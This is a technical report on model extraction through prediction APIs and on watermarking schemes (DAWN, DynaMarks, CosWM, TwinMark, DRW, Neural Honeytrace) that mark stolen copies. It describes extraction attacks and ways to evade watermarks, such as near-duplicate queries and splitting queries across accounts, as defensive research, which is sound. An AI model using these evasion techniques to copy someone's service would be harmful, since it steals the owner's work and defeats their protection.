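# Watermarking classifier prediction APIs against model extraction

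## How is a classifier copied through its API, and why do ordinary watermarks get lost?

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, to one of a fixed set of classes. Building a good one takes labelled data, computing time and expert work, so many companies keep the model on their own servers and sell its answers through a prediction API, a service that takes an input and returns the model's answer. Each answer still carries some information about the model, and a customer who gathers enough answers can train a new model on them. Researchers call this model extraction. The owner's model is the victim model, and the copy is the surrogate.

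A watermark is a pattern of behaviour that the owner plants in a model to recognise copies later. It gives the owner evidence of copying but does not prevent it. The first watermarks for neural networks were designed to detect theft in which a customer passes on the model file itself. They tend to disappear under extraction, in which the thief instead trains a new model on the original model's answers.

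### Copying a model from its answers

The attacker collects a set of inputs, sends each input x to the API and records the victim model's answer F(x). The attacker then trains the surrogate on the recorded pairs (x, F(x)). The attacker wants the surrogate to nearly match the victim model's accuracy on the same task, usually with few queries, since queries cost money and attract attention.

How much an attacker learns from each query depends on whether the API returns hard or soft labels. A hard label names only the top class, while a soft label gives a probability for every class, so the attacker also learns which classes the victim model gave similar probabilities. To train the surrogate on soft labels, the attacker minimises the cross-entropy −Σ yₖ log ŷₖ, where yₖ is the victim model's probability for class k and ŷₖ is the surrogate's. With hard labels, this becomes ordinary classifier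 training, with labels from the victim model instead of human annotators.

The attacker's main difficulty is finding inputs, because the owner's training data are private. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, showed that almost any large collection of natural images will do. Their attacker doesn't know the victim model's architecture, its training data or what its output classes mean. The attacker sends the model random images from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and uses the returned soft labels to train a surrogate, starting from a network that already recognises ImageNet objects. One victim model sorted birds into 200 species, only 1% of which appear among ImageNet's categories. Even when the photograph shows a teapot, the way this model spreads its probabilities over the species reflects the features it uses. A second version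 of the attack chooses images adaptively, favouring those that the victim model classifies confidently, that bring in neglected classes, or for which the surrogate's predictions still differ from the victim's. Orekondy and colleagues also built what they called a reasonable copy of a popular commercial image-analysis API for as little as $30.

An independent group, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), soon reproduced the attack in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*. They attacked five image classifiers with 100,000 ImageNet images each, and the surrogates recovered between 75% and 97% of the victim models' accuracy. The surrogates came closest on traffic signs, with 94.8% accuracy against the victim's 98.1%, and on a general set of 256 object categories. They did worst at grading eye disease from retina scans, with 53.5% against 71.1%.

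The high scores in the same study came from attacks on victim models that, like the surrogates, started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The attack did badly against a small traffic-sign network trained from scratch, where the surrogate reached only 54.5%, compared with the victim's 91.5%. It also did badly when the attacker sent retina scans to the other four classifiers, with no surrogate getting above 41.9%.

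The other family of attacks generates its own queries instead of relying on a large image collection. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) described the general procedure and improved on earlier versions. The attacker starts with a few natural examples per class, labels them through the API and trains a first, poor surrogate. The attacker then alters each example in the direction that most changes the surrogate's answer. In the simplest form, the new input is x + λ · sign(∇L), where ∇L is the gradient of the surrogate's training loss with respect to the input and λ is a step size. The altered inputs move towards the boundaries between classes, where new labels improve the surrogate most. The attacker sends them to the API, adds the answers to the training set, retrains and repeats, so the number of queries multiplies with every round.

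On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, ten seed images per class and 102,400 queries produced a surrogate that scored 97.9% for agreement with the victim model. On traffic signs, the same approach scored 47.6%, and a variant that randomly shifted the images' colours scored 62.5%. Later work treats this as a limit of the method. According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), gradient-based queries succeed only on small datasets. It adds that newer attacks that train a generator to produce queries need millions of them, whereas Knockoff Nets needs thousands. *D-ADD* (2025) states that gradient-based queries are mainly used to locate the victim model's decision boundaries, often in preparation for fooling it, and that the resulting copies are much less accurate than those from other attacks.

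Returning only hard labels hinders copying in some cases but barely affects it in others. In the 2018 experiments of Juuti and colleagues, soft labels raised agreement by at most three percentage points. In 2019, Atli and colleagues found that switching from soft to hard labels cut the surrogate's accuracy from 54.8% to 18.0% for the bird classifier, but only from 92.4% to 91.6% for traffic signs. They attributed the difference to the number of classes, since a hard label reveals less when there are hundreds of alternatives. That cannot be the whole explanation, because their surrogate of a ten-class model for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, also dropped from 71.1% to 53.6%.

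Researchers have since come to run extraction attacks routinely. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) ran Knockoff Nets using the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a ready-made software package, and also ran a simpler attack that queries the victim with an auxiliary dataset and trains on the returned probabilities. In *Class-feature Watermark*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested watermarks against extraction with 25,000 queries for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for ImageNette, a small image set, well below the 100,000 used in the 2019 reproduction. These experiments use public datasets and victim models that the researchers trained themselves, so they show that the attack is easy to run but provide little evidence of how often anyone copies a commercial service.

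Owners can try to detect an attack from the queries it sends. The PRADA detector measures the distances between a client's successive queries and raises an alarm when they stop following a normal distribution. In 2018 it detected every attack then known without a false alarm, but all of those attacks used synthetic queries. To detect the Knockoff Nets attack, Atli and colleagues trained a filter to recognise images unrelated to the victim model's task. It flagged at least 93% of the attacker's queries for four of the five classifiers, but only 63% for the general object classifier, whose legitimate inputs resemble ImageNet images. An attacker who knows the task and collects suitable images evades any such filter, because those queries look like an ordinary customer's. The group concluded that a strong but realistic attacker can copy such models undetected, and recommended more work on watermarks,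 which at least make it risky to sell the copy.

### Watermarks made for stolen files

The usual watermark of the time relied on a trigger set, a collection of secret inputs with labels chosen by the owner. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) gave the idea its standard form. The owner assigns a wrong label to each input in a set T, then trains the model to give those labels on T and correct answers elsewhere, each with a small error rate. A large neural network can do both because it has far more parameters than its task requires and can use the spare capacity to memorise arbitrary exceptions. Security researchers call this technique a backdoor, which is normally something an attacker plants.

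To test a suspected copy, the owner runs the trigger set through it. An independently trained model is unlikely to reproduce the same deliberate mistakes, so a high share of matches suggests copying. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues proposed a related scheme that uses a mark added to ordinary inputs as the trigger. For example, the owner might add a small white square to the corner of some training images and change their labels to a chosen answer, so that the trained model gives that answer when it sees the square.

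Adi and colleagues had in mind a vendor who sells trained models and a customer who redistributes them. This thief has the marked network and can only try to remove the mark. Their definition of a mark that is hard to remove therefore limits the thief's computing time. It also excludes thieves who train an accurate model from scratch, since someone with enough labelled data and computing power can always do that, and the resulting model will carry no mark. Extraction normally falls under this exclusion, because the thief trains a new model from scratch on labels that the victim model's API supplies at a low price.

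### The mark that nobody queries

*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo et al., 2020) describes a hand-built network small enough to work out on paper how a watermark is lost. The input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The correct answer is class 1 if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, and class 0 otherwise. As a trigger, the owner uses x₂ = −1, a value that never occurs in ordinary use, and assigns it class 1 for any x₁.

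The victim model computes

ŷ = σ( R(x₁) + 2·R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 2 − 1 )

Here R(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the model predicts class 1 when the sum in the bracket is positive.

For an ordinary input, R(x₂) is x₂ and R(x₂ + 2) is x₂ + 2. The bracket becomes x₁ + 2x₂ − x₂ − 2 + 2 − 1, or x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is positive exactly when the correct answer is class 1. At the trigger, R(−1) is 0 and R(−1 + 2) is 1, so the bracket becomes x₁ + 0 − 1 + 2 − 1 = x₁. This is positive whenever x₁ is above zero, so the model outputs class 1, as the owner wanted. For any x₂ between −2 and 1, the network in effect computes x₁ + |x₂| − 1, so it treats −1 as though it were +1.

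Now an attacker queries the victim model with ordinary inputs and trains a surrogate on the answers. The surrogate that Jia and colleagues report is

ŷ = σ( 0.96·R(x₁) + 0.54·R(x₂) + 0.54·R(x₂) − 1 )

On ordinary inputs the bracket is 0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ − 1, very close to the victim model's x₁ + x₂ − 1. The two models disagree only between their dividing lines, on about 3% of the square of possible inputs. At x₂ = −1, however, both terms in x₂ are zero and the bracket is 0.96x₁ − 1. Its largest value, at x₁ = 1, is −0.04, and σ(−0.04) is about 0.49, so the surrogate answers class 0 for every x₁ and the watermark is lost.

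| Input (x₁, x₂) | Victim model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.6), ordinary | 0.57, class 1 | 0.58, class 1 |
| (0.3, 0.4), ordinary | 0.43, class 0 | 0.43, class 0 |
| (0.5, −1), trigger | 0.62, class 1 | 0.37, class 0 |
| (1, −1), trigger | 0.73, class 1 | 0.49, class 0 |

The mark was lost without the attacker trying to remove it. The functions |x₂| and R(x₂) are identical for positive x₂, so no number of ordinary queries can distinguish them. This is true even though the victim model's term in R(x₂ + 2), which produces the mark, contributes to every ordinary answer. An attacker who happened to query points near x₂ = −1 would have copied the mark too. A trigger's strangeness makes it good evidence for the owner, because no independent model would answer it that way by accident, but it also makes an attacker unlikely to query anything like it.

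The authors chose the numbers in this example to make a point, so they also examined a trained network. They watermarked a small digit classifier with 32 hidden neurons, using a 3 × 3 pixel white square as the trigger, following Zhang and colleagues, and recorded which neurons became active. Stamped images activated fewer neurons than ordinary digits did, and different ones. Training had roughly split the network into one part for the task and another for the watermark, and queries with ordinary digits mostly activate the task part. In their 2020 extraction tests, copies of models with this kind of watermark gave the owner's chosen answer on fewer than 10% of trigger inputs at best. In 2025, Xiao and colleagues left two ordinary backdoors out of their extraction comparison because they transferred so poorly to copies. A third, Blend, transferred less well than the strongest watermarks designed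 to transfer.

### Two ways to get the mark into the copy

A watermark can reach the surrogate only if it affects the answers the attacker collects. The owner can arrange this at the API or in the model.

An API-side watermark changes some of the API's answers before they reach the client. Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) introduced DAWN as the first scheme of this type. It returns a wrong class for a small share of queries, under 0.5% in their examples, and keeps those queries as the trigger set. When the attacker trains a surrogate on the answers, the surrogate learns the watermark too. The owner doesn't need to retrain the victim model, but has to build the trigger set from whatever inputs the client sends and can't control how the client trains.

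A trained-in watermark is built into the victim model during training, so the model's ordinary answers carry the mark without being altered afterward. Entangled watermarks do this by making the network represent trigger inputs and ordinary inputs with the same internal features, so a surrogate that learns the task tends to learn the mark too. The owner can choose the triggers freely, but training is more complicated and the model may lose some accuracy.

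This report compares the schemes on four requirements. Szyller and colleagues proposed a longer list in 2019, based partly on one by Adi and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues proposed a list of six in 2025. The lists overlap considerably.

Utility means the protected service stays almost as accurate for honest customers as the unprotected one. An API-side scheme cannot distinguish attackers from other clients, so every client receives wrong answers at the same rate. Atli and colleagues pointed out that in some uses, such as malware detection, deliberate wrong answers may be unacceptable, however rare.

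A watermark resists removal if an attacker cannot remove it without badly reducing the surrogate's accuracy. Anyone can erase a watermark by ruining the model, so tests of resistance always compare the loss of the mark with the loss of accuracy. The attacker can try to remove the mark while training the surrogate or afterwards, and the 2025 list has separate properties for surviving extraction and surviving later removal.

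For proof to be reliable, a surrogate must have a high watermark success rate, which is the share of trigger inputs on which a model gives the owner's chosen answer. The same share, called the false-match rate, must be low for a model that somebody trained independently. A dishonest claimant also should not be able to invent a trigger set after the fact that happens to fit someone else's model, so Xiao and colleagues have the owner deposit timestamped watermark samples with a trusted platform before any dispute arises. The owner or a judge must also be able to query the suspected model, so this kind of proof does not work against a thief who uses the surrogate only in private.

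The last requirement, which Szyller and colleagues added for DAWN, is a link to the client who stole the model. An API-side scheme can provide this link because clients send different queries and therefore receive different trigger sets. A mark trained into a single victim model is the same for every client, so a match can show that someone copied the model but not who. The 2025 list omits this requirement. Even at the API, the link is harder to keep when an attacker spreads queries over several accounts, and DAWN's designers required the link to hold in that case too.

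## How does DAWN mark a copy by changing a few answers?

DAWN runs as a layer between the victim model and the clients of its prediction API. For each query, it returns either the model's real answer or a wrong one. When it changes the answer, it adds the input to that client's trigger set.

### From query to answer

Suppose a client sends a photograph x. The victim model computes class probabilities for it as usual. DAWN also computes HMAC-SHA-256 of the photograph, using a key that only the owner holds. HMAC-SHA-256 is a standard keyed hash function that turns an input of any length into 256 bits. The same key and input always produce the same bits, but the bits look random to anyone without the key.

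DAWN splits the 256 bits into two halves. It reads the first 128 bits as a whole number h, which lies between 0 and 2¹²⁸ − 1, and alters the answer if

h < r · 2¹²⁸

where r is the watermark ratio, the share of queries that receive an altered answer. Hash values spread evenly over their range, so a fraction r of all inputs falls below the line. With r at 0.5%, DAWN alters about one answer in 200.

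The table below uses invented hash values, rescaled to run from 0 to 9,999 to make the rule easier to follow. At a watermark ratio of 0.5%, DAWN alters the answer when the value is below 50.

| Query | Hash value | Answer sent |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a cat | 6,120 | cat |
| Photo of a truck | 31 | bus (altered) |
| The same truck photo, from another client | 31 | bus (altered) |
| The truck photo with one pixel changed | 8,402 | truck |

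DAWN chooses the wrong answer by shuffling the highest class probabilities, using the second half of the hash as the key. If the victim model gave the truck photo 0.80 for truck, 0.15 for bus and 0.04 for car, the shuffled answer might be 0.80 for bus, 0.15 for car and 0.04 for truck. A client who receives hard labels sees only "bus".

An altered answer looks as confident as a real one because it contains the same probabilities in a different order. DAWN shuffles only the top classes, which keeps the mistake believable. In a model with hundreds of classes, shuffling the whole list would usually give the highest probability to an absurd class, and an attacker could spot the answer and discard it.

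Using separate halves for the two steps keeps the choice of wrong answer independent of how the input was selected. Every altered input has a small number in its first half, and at a ratio of 0.5% the first seven bits are always zero, but the second half has no such pattern.

### The same input, the same answer

In DAWN, Szyller and colleagues made both the decision to alter an answer and the shuffle depend on the input and the key, so repeating a query gives the same result. If the API picked queries at random instead, an attacker could expose the watermark by asking twice. An altered answer would usually change on the second attempt, and the attacker would drop every input that had received two different answers.

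DAWN uses the same key for all clients of a model, so two clients who compare their answers to the same photograph will also find that they agree. The key must stay secret, because anyone who had it could compute which answers were false and remove them from the training data.

There is a cost for honest customers, who cannot correct a false answer by sending the same input again.

### Inputs that are almost the same

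The last row of the table shows a weakness in hashing the raw input. Changing a single pixel changes the hash completely but almost never changes the victim model's real answer. An attacker could send each input twice, the second time with a change too small to see, and discard the pairs whose answers differ.

At a watermark ratio of 0.5%, this would remove nearly the whole watermark. Of 100,000 inputs, DAWN would alter the answers to about 500 on each pass, but to only two or three on both. The attacker would pay for twice as many queries and lose about 1,000 inputs, but the remaining 99,000 or so would have almost no false labels.

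DAWN addresses this by applying a mapping function to each input before hashing it. The function converts the input to a simpler code and should give near-identical inputs the same code, so that they have the same hash and DAWN treats them the same way. If DAWN alters the answer for the truck photograph, it also alters the answer for the version with one changed pixel, using the same shuffle.

Choosing how coarse to make the code is difficult. A fine code lets an attacker escape with slightly larger changes, but a coarse one groups images that are merely alike, so a customer who photographs similar objects may get a run of wrong answers instead of an occasional one. With any fixed set of codes, two almost identical inputs can also lie on opposite sides of the line between two codes, so they may be treated differently.

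In their main experiments, Szyller and colleagues replaced the mapping function with the identity function, which leaves the input unchanged. Those experiments show whether a surrogate learns individual false answers, but not how well the complete system performs when an attacker sends near-duplicates, or how grouping similar inputs affects the surrogate. The effect of grouping matters most for PRADA-type attacks, which build new queries by modifying earlier ones.

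### How each client gets its own trigger set

DAWN uses the same key for every client. If Alice sends 100,000 photographs at a ratio of 0.5%, DAWN alters about 500 of the answers, and the inputs that received those answers form her trigger set. Other clients generally have different trigger sets because they send different inputs. When the owner finds a suspicious model, they can run each client's triggers through it and see which client's false answers it repeats.

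Two clients' trigger sets differ only as much as their queries do. If Alice and Bob both followed the Knockoff Nets recipe and each drew 100,000 images at random from the 1.2 million in ImageNet, they would share about 8,300 images and about 42 of their 500 triggers. A surrogate that had learned all of Alice's triggers would therefore match roughly 8% of Bob's, which is easy to tell from a full match. But if both sent the same ready-made image collection, their trigger sets would be identical, and no one could tell from a match which of them had trained the model.

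Keeping the sets separate also makes the watermark appear stronger in a test. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025), a later watermarking framework that uses DAWN as a baseline, assumes by default that extraction attackers send half of all queries. Under that assumption, if an owner pooled all clients' triggers, about half of the triggers would never have reached the attacker. A surrogate that had learned every false answer it received would then score only a little over 50% on the pooled set, but it could score 100% on the attacker's own triggers.

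### Why the surrogate learns the false answers

Because DAWN uses a hash to choose the false answers, they follow no pattern. Other truck photographs got correct labels, and no general rule about trucks and buses explains why this one came back as "bus". A surrogate that learned only the general rules of the task would answer "truck", which does not match the trigger's false label.

Training nevertheless pushes the surrogate to learn the exception. Its loss on a hard-labelled example is −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the recorded label. If the surrogate gives "bus" a probability of 0.01, its loss on the truck photograph is 4.6. On an ordinary example where it gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the loss is 0.05. The false answer therefore adds about as much loss as 90 ordinary examples, and further training reduces that loss by fitting the one photograph. A large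 network can memorise many such exceptions.

In DAWN, the thief's model memorises the watermark as it trains on the changed answers to inputs the thief chose. The mark therefore doesn't have to transfer through ordinary answers, as it did in earlier trigger-set schemes, where the victim model memorised it first.

*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) tested the older kind of watermark in classifiers that represent each input as a very long vector, and in conventional neural networks for comparison. The triggers lay far from ordinary inputs. An attacker queried the victims with ordinary data and trained surrogates from scratch on the hard labels. On all four datasets, the surrogates agreed closely with their victims, but their matches on the triggers fell to the level of chance. Under DAWN, an attacker cannot miss the triggers in this way, because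 an input becomes a trigger only when a client queries it.

DAWN does not mark the victim model itself, so the owner can add it to a classifier that is already in service, and can later change the watermark ratio, without retraining. For the same reason, DAWN offers no evidence against someone who steals the model file and runs it directly.

The watermark works only if the surrogate memorises the changed answers during training. An attacker may try to prevent this by filtering out suspicious labels or using regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting individual examples.

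### The extraction experiments

Szyller and colleagues tested DAWN on six victim models, using the PRADA and Knockoff Nets attacks. For each victim, they compared the accuracy of a surrogate trained on unaltered answers with that of one trained on answers from DAWN, and measured the second surrogate's watermark success rate. They posted the work in 2019, last revised it in July 2021, and also published it as a peer-reviewed conference paper.

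The six surrogates in DAWN's main results repeated between 71% and 100% of their false labels. A surrogate that reproduced the victim's real answers instead would have repeated almost none, so all six had memorised most of their false labels.

The watermark sometimes lowered the surrogate's accuracy. On MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset, the surrogate scored 95% without DAWN and 79% with it. This loss affects the thief's copy, not the victim model, so it may add to the deterrent. But 16 points is a large drop for a small share of wrong labels to cause. Ordinary variation between training runs could account for part of it, so an owner can't count on DAWN to make a copy less accurate.

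The paper's figures do not fully agree. The text puts the watermark success rate at 66% or more, but the lowest value in the main results is 71%. The difference is larger for one traffic-sign classifier, a ResNet-34 (a standard 34-layer image network), whose surrogate has a success rate of 100% in the main results but 72.54% in two later tables. Either value would support the claim that the surrogate learned the watermark, but they lead to different expectations about how much of the mark an attacker would have to remove.

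Both attacks treat the API's answers as correct and train on all of them without trying to avoid DAWN, so these experiments test whether the watermark survives ordinary copying. A thief who knows about the scheme can do more to evade it, both while training the surrogate and afterwards, for example by fine-tuning the surrogate or extracting a second copy from it.

An independent comparison supports the basic result. *Customized Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks via Label Distribution Perturbation* (2022) applied several existing watermarks to ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher's answers much as extraction does. Only the marks from DAWN and CosWM, which puts a signal into the model's answers, survived well in the student. It also found DAWN's overall performance significantly lower than that of the other schemes,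 which illustrates the drawback of returning false answers.

### When several accounts share the queries

An attacker can open several accounts, split the queries among them and train one surrogate on all the answers. The attacker can't identify the changed answers by comparing accounts, because every account gets the same answer to the same input. But splitting the queries leaves each account with fewer triggers.

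In an attack with 100,000 queries and a watermark ratio of 0.5%, the surrogate receives about 500 false answers, however many accounts take part. The next table shows how many of these belong to each account and the ratio needed to give each account 100 triggers, a number chosen only for illustration.

| Accounts | Queries per account | Triggers per account at 0.5% | Ratio needed for 100 triggers each |
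|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 500 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 50 | 1% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.5 | 100% |

The watermark ratio has to rise in proportion to the number of accounts to keep the number of triggers per account fixed. Szyller and colleagues therefore need a higher ratio to preserve the link to each client when clients collude. The higher ratio applies to honest customers too. The increase may be tolerable with ten accounts, but with 100 the service in this example would have to give a false answer to one query in ten, and with 1,000 it would have to falsify every answer.

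The owner can also combine the triggers of several accounts if separate evidence, such as a shared payment card, links them. The 500 false answers in the surrogate then count as one set again. Without such evidence, searching all clients for accounts that match is risky when each has only a handful of triggers. If an innocent client's five triggers each had a 10% chance of matching an unrelated model, all five would match once in 100,000 cases, so a service with 100,000 such clients should expect one of them to match by accident.

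## Which other schemes alter the API's answers?

DAWN's false labels follow no pattern, so a surrogate has to memorise them one by one. Later designs change answers according to a secret rule, which a surrogate can learn along with the task. Some move a little probability between classes on many queries. Others return false labels more often for inputs that resemble a secret trigger.

### A shifted answer and a flipped one

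Suppose a victim model assigns a photograph of a truck probabilities of 0.92 for truck, 0.05 for bus and 0.03 for car. The owner could move 0.12 of the probability from truck to bus, or replace the whole answer with one that gives car a high probability.

| Answer | Truck | Bus | Car | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 | truck |
| Probability shift | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.03 | truck |
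| Flipped label | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.94 | car |

Shifting the class probabilities without changing the top class doesn't affect a customer who only wants to know what the photograph shows. But if the API returns only hard labels, the shifted answer is identical to the unmarked one, and a surrogate trained on it doesn't learn the watermark. Flipping the label changes the top class, so the watermark remains in hard-label answers, but the change also misleads honest customers.

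### Random shifts: DynaMarks

*DynaMarks* (Chakraborty, Xing and colleagues, 2022) uses shifts of this kind. For each class, the owner chooses three secret settings: a confidence range, a range of amounts to shift, and the odds of each class receiving the shifted probability. When the victim's top probability falls within the confidence range, DynaMarks draws an amount Δp at random, picks a receiving class according to the odds, and moves Δp from the top class to that class.

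In the experiments, DynaMarks altered answers with a top probability between 0.9 and 1, and Δp lay between 0.01 and 0.19. One secretly chosen class out of ten had odds of 2/11, and the other nine had 1/11 each. The top probability could not fall below 0.71 (0.9 − 0.19), so the top class never changed and the victim's accuracy stayed the same. With these settings, an API that returned only labels would pass on no watermark.

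DynaMarks has no trigger set. To test a suspected model, the owner sends it ordinary labelled images and collects the probabilities that it gives to each class, grouped by the true class of the image. The owner then measures how far these distributions lie from the victim's unaltered answers and from its altered ones. The test statistic is

η = (distance from the unaltered answers) / (distance from the altered answers)

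A value above 1 means that the suspect is closer to the altered answers, which counts as a match.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the scheme in 2022 on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The attacker queried the victim with images from its own training set and trained on the returned probabilities. Every surrogate scored above 1. Those with a different architecture from the victim scored 2.57, 1.93 and 1.64 on the three datasets. Models trained independently on half of the original data scored 0.19, 0.54 and 0.58.

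DynaMarks draws a new shift for every query, so an attacker who sends the same image twice will see that something is changing the answers. But averaging the answers does not recover the originals, because the top class always loses probability. After the attacker averaged 100 answers per image, the scores were still 2.52, 2.56 and 1.80.

The average shift is 0.10, of which about 0.018 goes to the secretly favoured class and about 0.009 to each of the others. Most of the mark is therefore a general drop in confidence, and only a small part depends on the owner's secret choice of class. An independent model that is less confident than the victim might also be closer to the altered answers than to the original ones. The evidence covers only one type of independent model per dataset, which is too few to rule this out.

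Chakraborty and colleagues had three objections to DAWN. First, it needs a trusted server to record which queries received false answers, so it cannot protect a model that runs on customers' phones or other devices, where the owner never sees the queries. DynaMarks can run on the device and needs no record of the queries. Second, false answers are unacceptable in some fields, such as cancer diagnosis, an objection Atli and colleagues had raised before. Third, an attacker can expose false labels by sending near-identical images. DAWN's mapping function should prevent this, but the main experiments ran without it.

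If DynaMarks uses the same secret settings for all customers' answers, a match cannot show which customer made the copy.

### Regular shifts: CosWM and TwinMark

Charette, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Cosine Model Watermarking Against Ensemble Distillation*, replaced random shifts with a wave. Their scheme, CosWM, turns each image x into a single number p(x) by projecting it onto a secret direction. It then changes the probability q of one chosen class to

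q̂ = (q + ε(1 + cos(f · p(x)))) / (1 + 2ε)

where f is a secret frequency and ε sets the strength. The other classes share the opposite wave, so the probabilities still add up to 1. With ε at 0.05, a probability of 0.80 becomes anything from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on p(x). CosWM alters every answer, and the owner also trains the victim with the wave in place to limit the loss of accuracy.

A surrogate that imitates these probabilities closely must reproduce the wave. To detect the wave, the owner queries the suspected model with images that the attacker had sent to the API, sorts the answers by p(x) and looks for a peak at frequency f. About 100 images were enough to detect it in a surrogate copied from one model.

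CosWM's wave was designed to catch an attacker who queries several companies' models and trains on the average of their answers. Averaging a marked model's answers with those of seven unmarked models usually removes a false label from DAWN, but it only reduces the wave to one-eighth of its height and doesn't change its frequency. In the 2022 tests on CIFAR-10, CosWM and DAWN identified surrogates about equally well when the attacker used one model or averaged two. With four or eight models, CosWM did clearly better, though it needed a stronger wave.

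CosWM did much worse in a later test. In *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark*, Karim, Feigl and colleagues (2026) reran it with its published detector on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The detector found the wave in nine of ten victim models but in none of the surrogates. In the 2022 tests by Charette and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a surrogate copied from a single marked model had shown a clear peak at the secret frequency. The newer result shows that CosWM's early results do not automatically carry over to a harder dataset. Karim and colleagues caution, however, that their result compares particular implementations and choices of test images, so it does not show that the wave always fails.

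TwinMark hides a 64-bit message in the logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. Each time the model predicts a given class, TwinMark adds the same small pattern to its logits. The pattern encodes the message, with a different secret set of bits reversed for each class. To check a suspect model, the owner averages its logits over many images of each class, undoes the reversals and reads the message. On CIFAR-100, this detected all ten surrogate models trained on the victim's probabilities. On average, 11% of the bits were wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

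This works well only if the victim is trained with the pattern. When Karim and colleagues added the logit pattern to a finished model, they detected only two of ten surrogates. Their full method also trains the model to keep its own scores out of the directions that the pattern uses, which makes the pattern easier to read. TwinMark needs the full set of probabilities or logits, and Karim and colleagues make no claims about hard-label APIs.

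Two other designs also rely on training. *Customized Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks via Label Distribution Perturbation* trains the victim to give probabilities that differ from an ordinary model's in a chosen way, so that a surrogate copies the difference. In *Exposing Model Theft*, Tang, Wigington and colleagues (2023) have the victim memorise preset watermarks in its final decision layers, which turn internal features into an answer. They report that the watermark then transfers to copies much more readily while the API stays useful.

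### Passing a shift through hard labels

A surrogate trained on hard labels can learn a probability shift if the API does not always return the most likely class. *Distillation-Resistant Watermarking for Model Protection in NLP* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2022) adapts CosWM to text in this way. Its scheme, DRW, computes a secret number from a word in the input and uses it to set the answer's position on CosWM's wave. DRW uses a second secret number to choose which inputs to mark, about half of them in the experiments.

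For a hard-label API, DRW draws the label at random according to the shifted probabilities. In the truck example, the API would answer "bus" 17% of the time, compared with 5% if it drew from the unmarked probabilities. The shift can't be detected from one answer, but over many inputs the share of each label rises and falls with the wave, and the surrogate learns those shares.

Zhao and colleagues tested DRW in 2022 on four language tasks, including judging whether film reviews were positive and finding names in news articles. They ranked suspected models by the strength of the wave in their answers. On all four tasks, every surrogate ranked above every independent model, whether the attacker trained it on soft or hard labels. On the film review task with soft labels, the signal-to-noise ratio was at least 18.8 for surrogates and at most 4.8 for independent models.

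DRW can also use a different key for each customer, which would let the owner trace a stolen model to the customer who extracted it, something DynaMarks can't do. But random labels are wrong more often than the most likely class. If the API draws a new label each time, an attacker can also repeat a query and count the answers to estimate the probabilities, which a hard label normally hides.

### Flipping labels near a secret trigger

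*Neural Honeytrace* flips labels mainly on inputs that resemble a secret trigger. The trigger images are ordinary pictures spliced together, and the owner wants a surrogate to assign them to a chosen target class. The attacker never sends these images, so the surrogate has to learn about the trigger from other pictures.

For each query, Neural Honeytrace reads the victim's last hidden layer, which holds the features that the network uses to choose a class. It compares them with the features of the stored triggers and computes a similarity score

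s = d − (average squared distance to the triggers)

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where d is a setting that controls how many queries count as similar. When the victim is at least 95% confident, the scheme uses s² in place of s, which weakens the watermark on inputs that the model recognises easily.

Neural Honeytrace then mixes the victim's logits with typical logits for the target class, giving the typical logits a weight of s². It also replaces the answer with the target class with probability s³. The owner can adjust both exponents, and the experiments used 2 and 3. At a similarity s of 0.2, the second step replaces fewer than one answer in 100. At 0.5 it replaces one in eight, and at 0.9 nearly three in four.

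A surrogate trained on these answers learns that the target class becomes more likely as an image's features approach those of the trigger. When the owner later queries the surrogate with a trigger, it tends to extrapolate from this pattern and predict the target class. The victim model needs no retraining, so the owner can change the trigger or remove the watermark at any time.

Mixing suits APIs that return soft labels, because it encodes the similarity in the label's probabilities. A hard label reveals the similarity only when mixing raises the target class's probability above the original class's. For APIs that return hard labels, the random flips encode the similarity in how often each label appears over many similar queries, much as DRW's random labels encode the wave.

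### How Neural Honeytrace performed

The experiments covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the object categories of Caltech-256 and the 200 bird species of CUB-200. Attackers used 50,000 queries, either random public images, as in Knockoff Nets, or synthetic images built with the PRADA approach. They tried ten attacks in total, including plain copying, training on hard labels only and several methods for recovering the original answers.

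The comparison included DAWN, entangled watermarks, Composite Backdoor and MEA-Defender. The last two use spliced images as triggers and require training the victim model. The table gives the average watermark success rate over the ten attacks, followed by the lowest.

| Dataset | DAWN | Entangled | Composite | MEA-Defender | Neural Honeytrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44% / 6% | 21% / 2% | 27% / 11% | 42% / 12% | 59% / 37% |
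| CIFAR-100 | 42% / 2% | 6% / 0% | 15% / 7% | 20% / 2% | 56% / 30% |
| Caltech-256 | 41% / 1% | 2% / 0% | 3% / 0% | 23% / 8% | 40% / 20% |
| CUB-200 | 41% / 0.2% | 26% / 2% | 46% / 0% | 54% / 4% | 44% / 26% |

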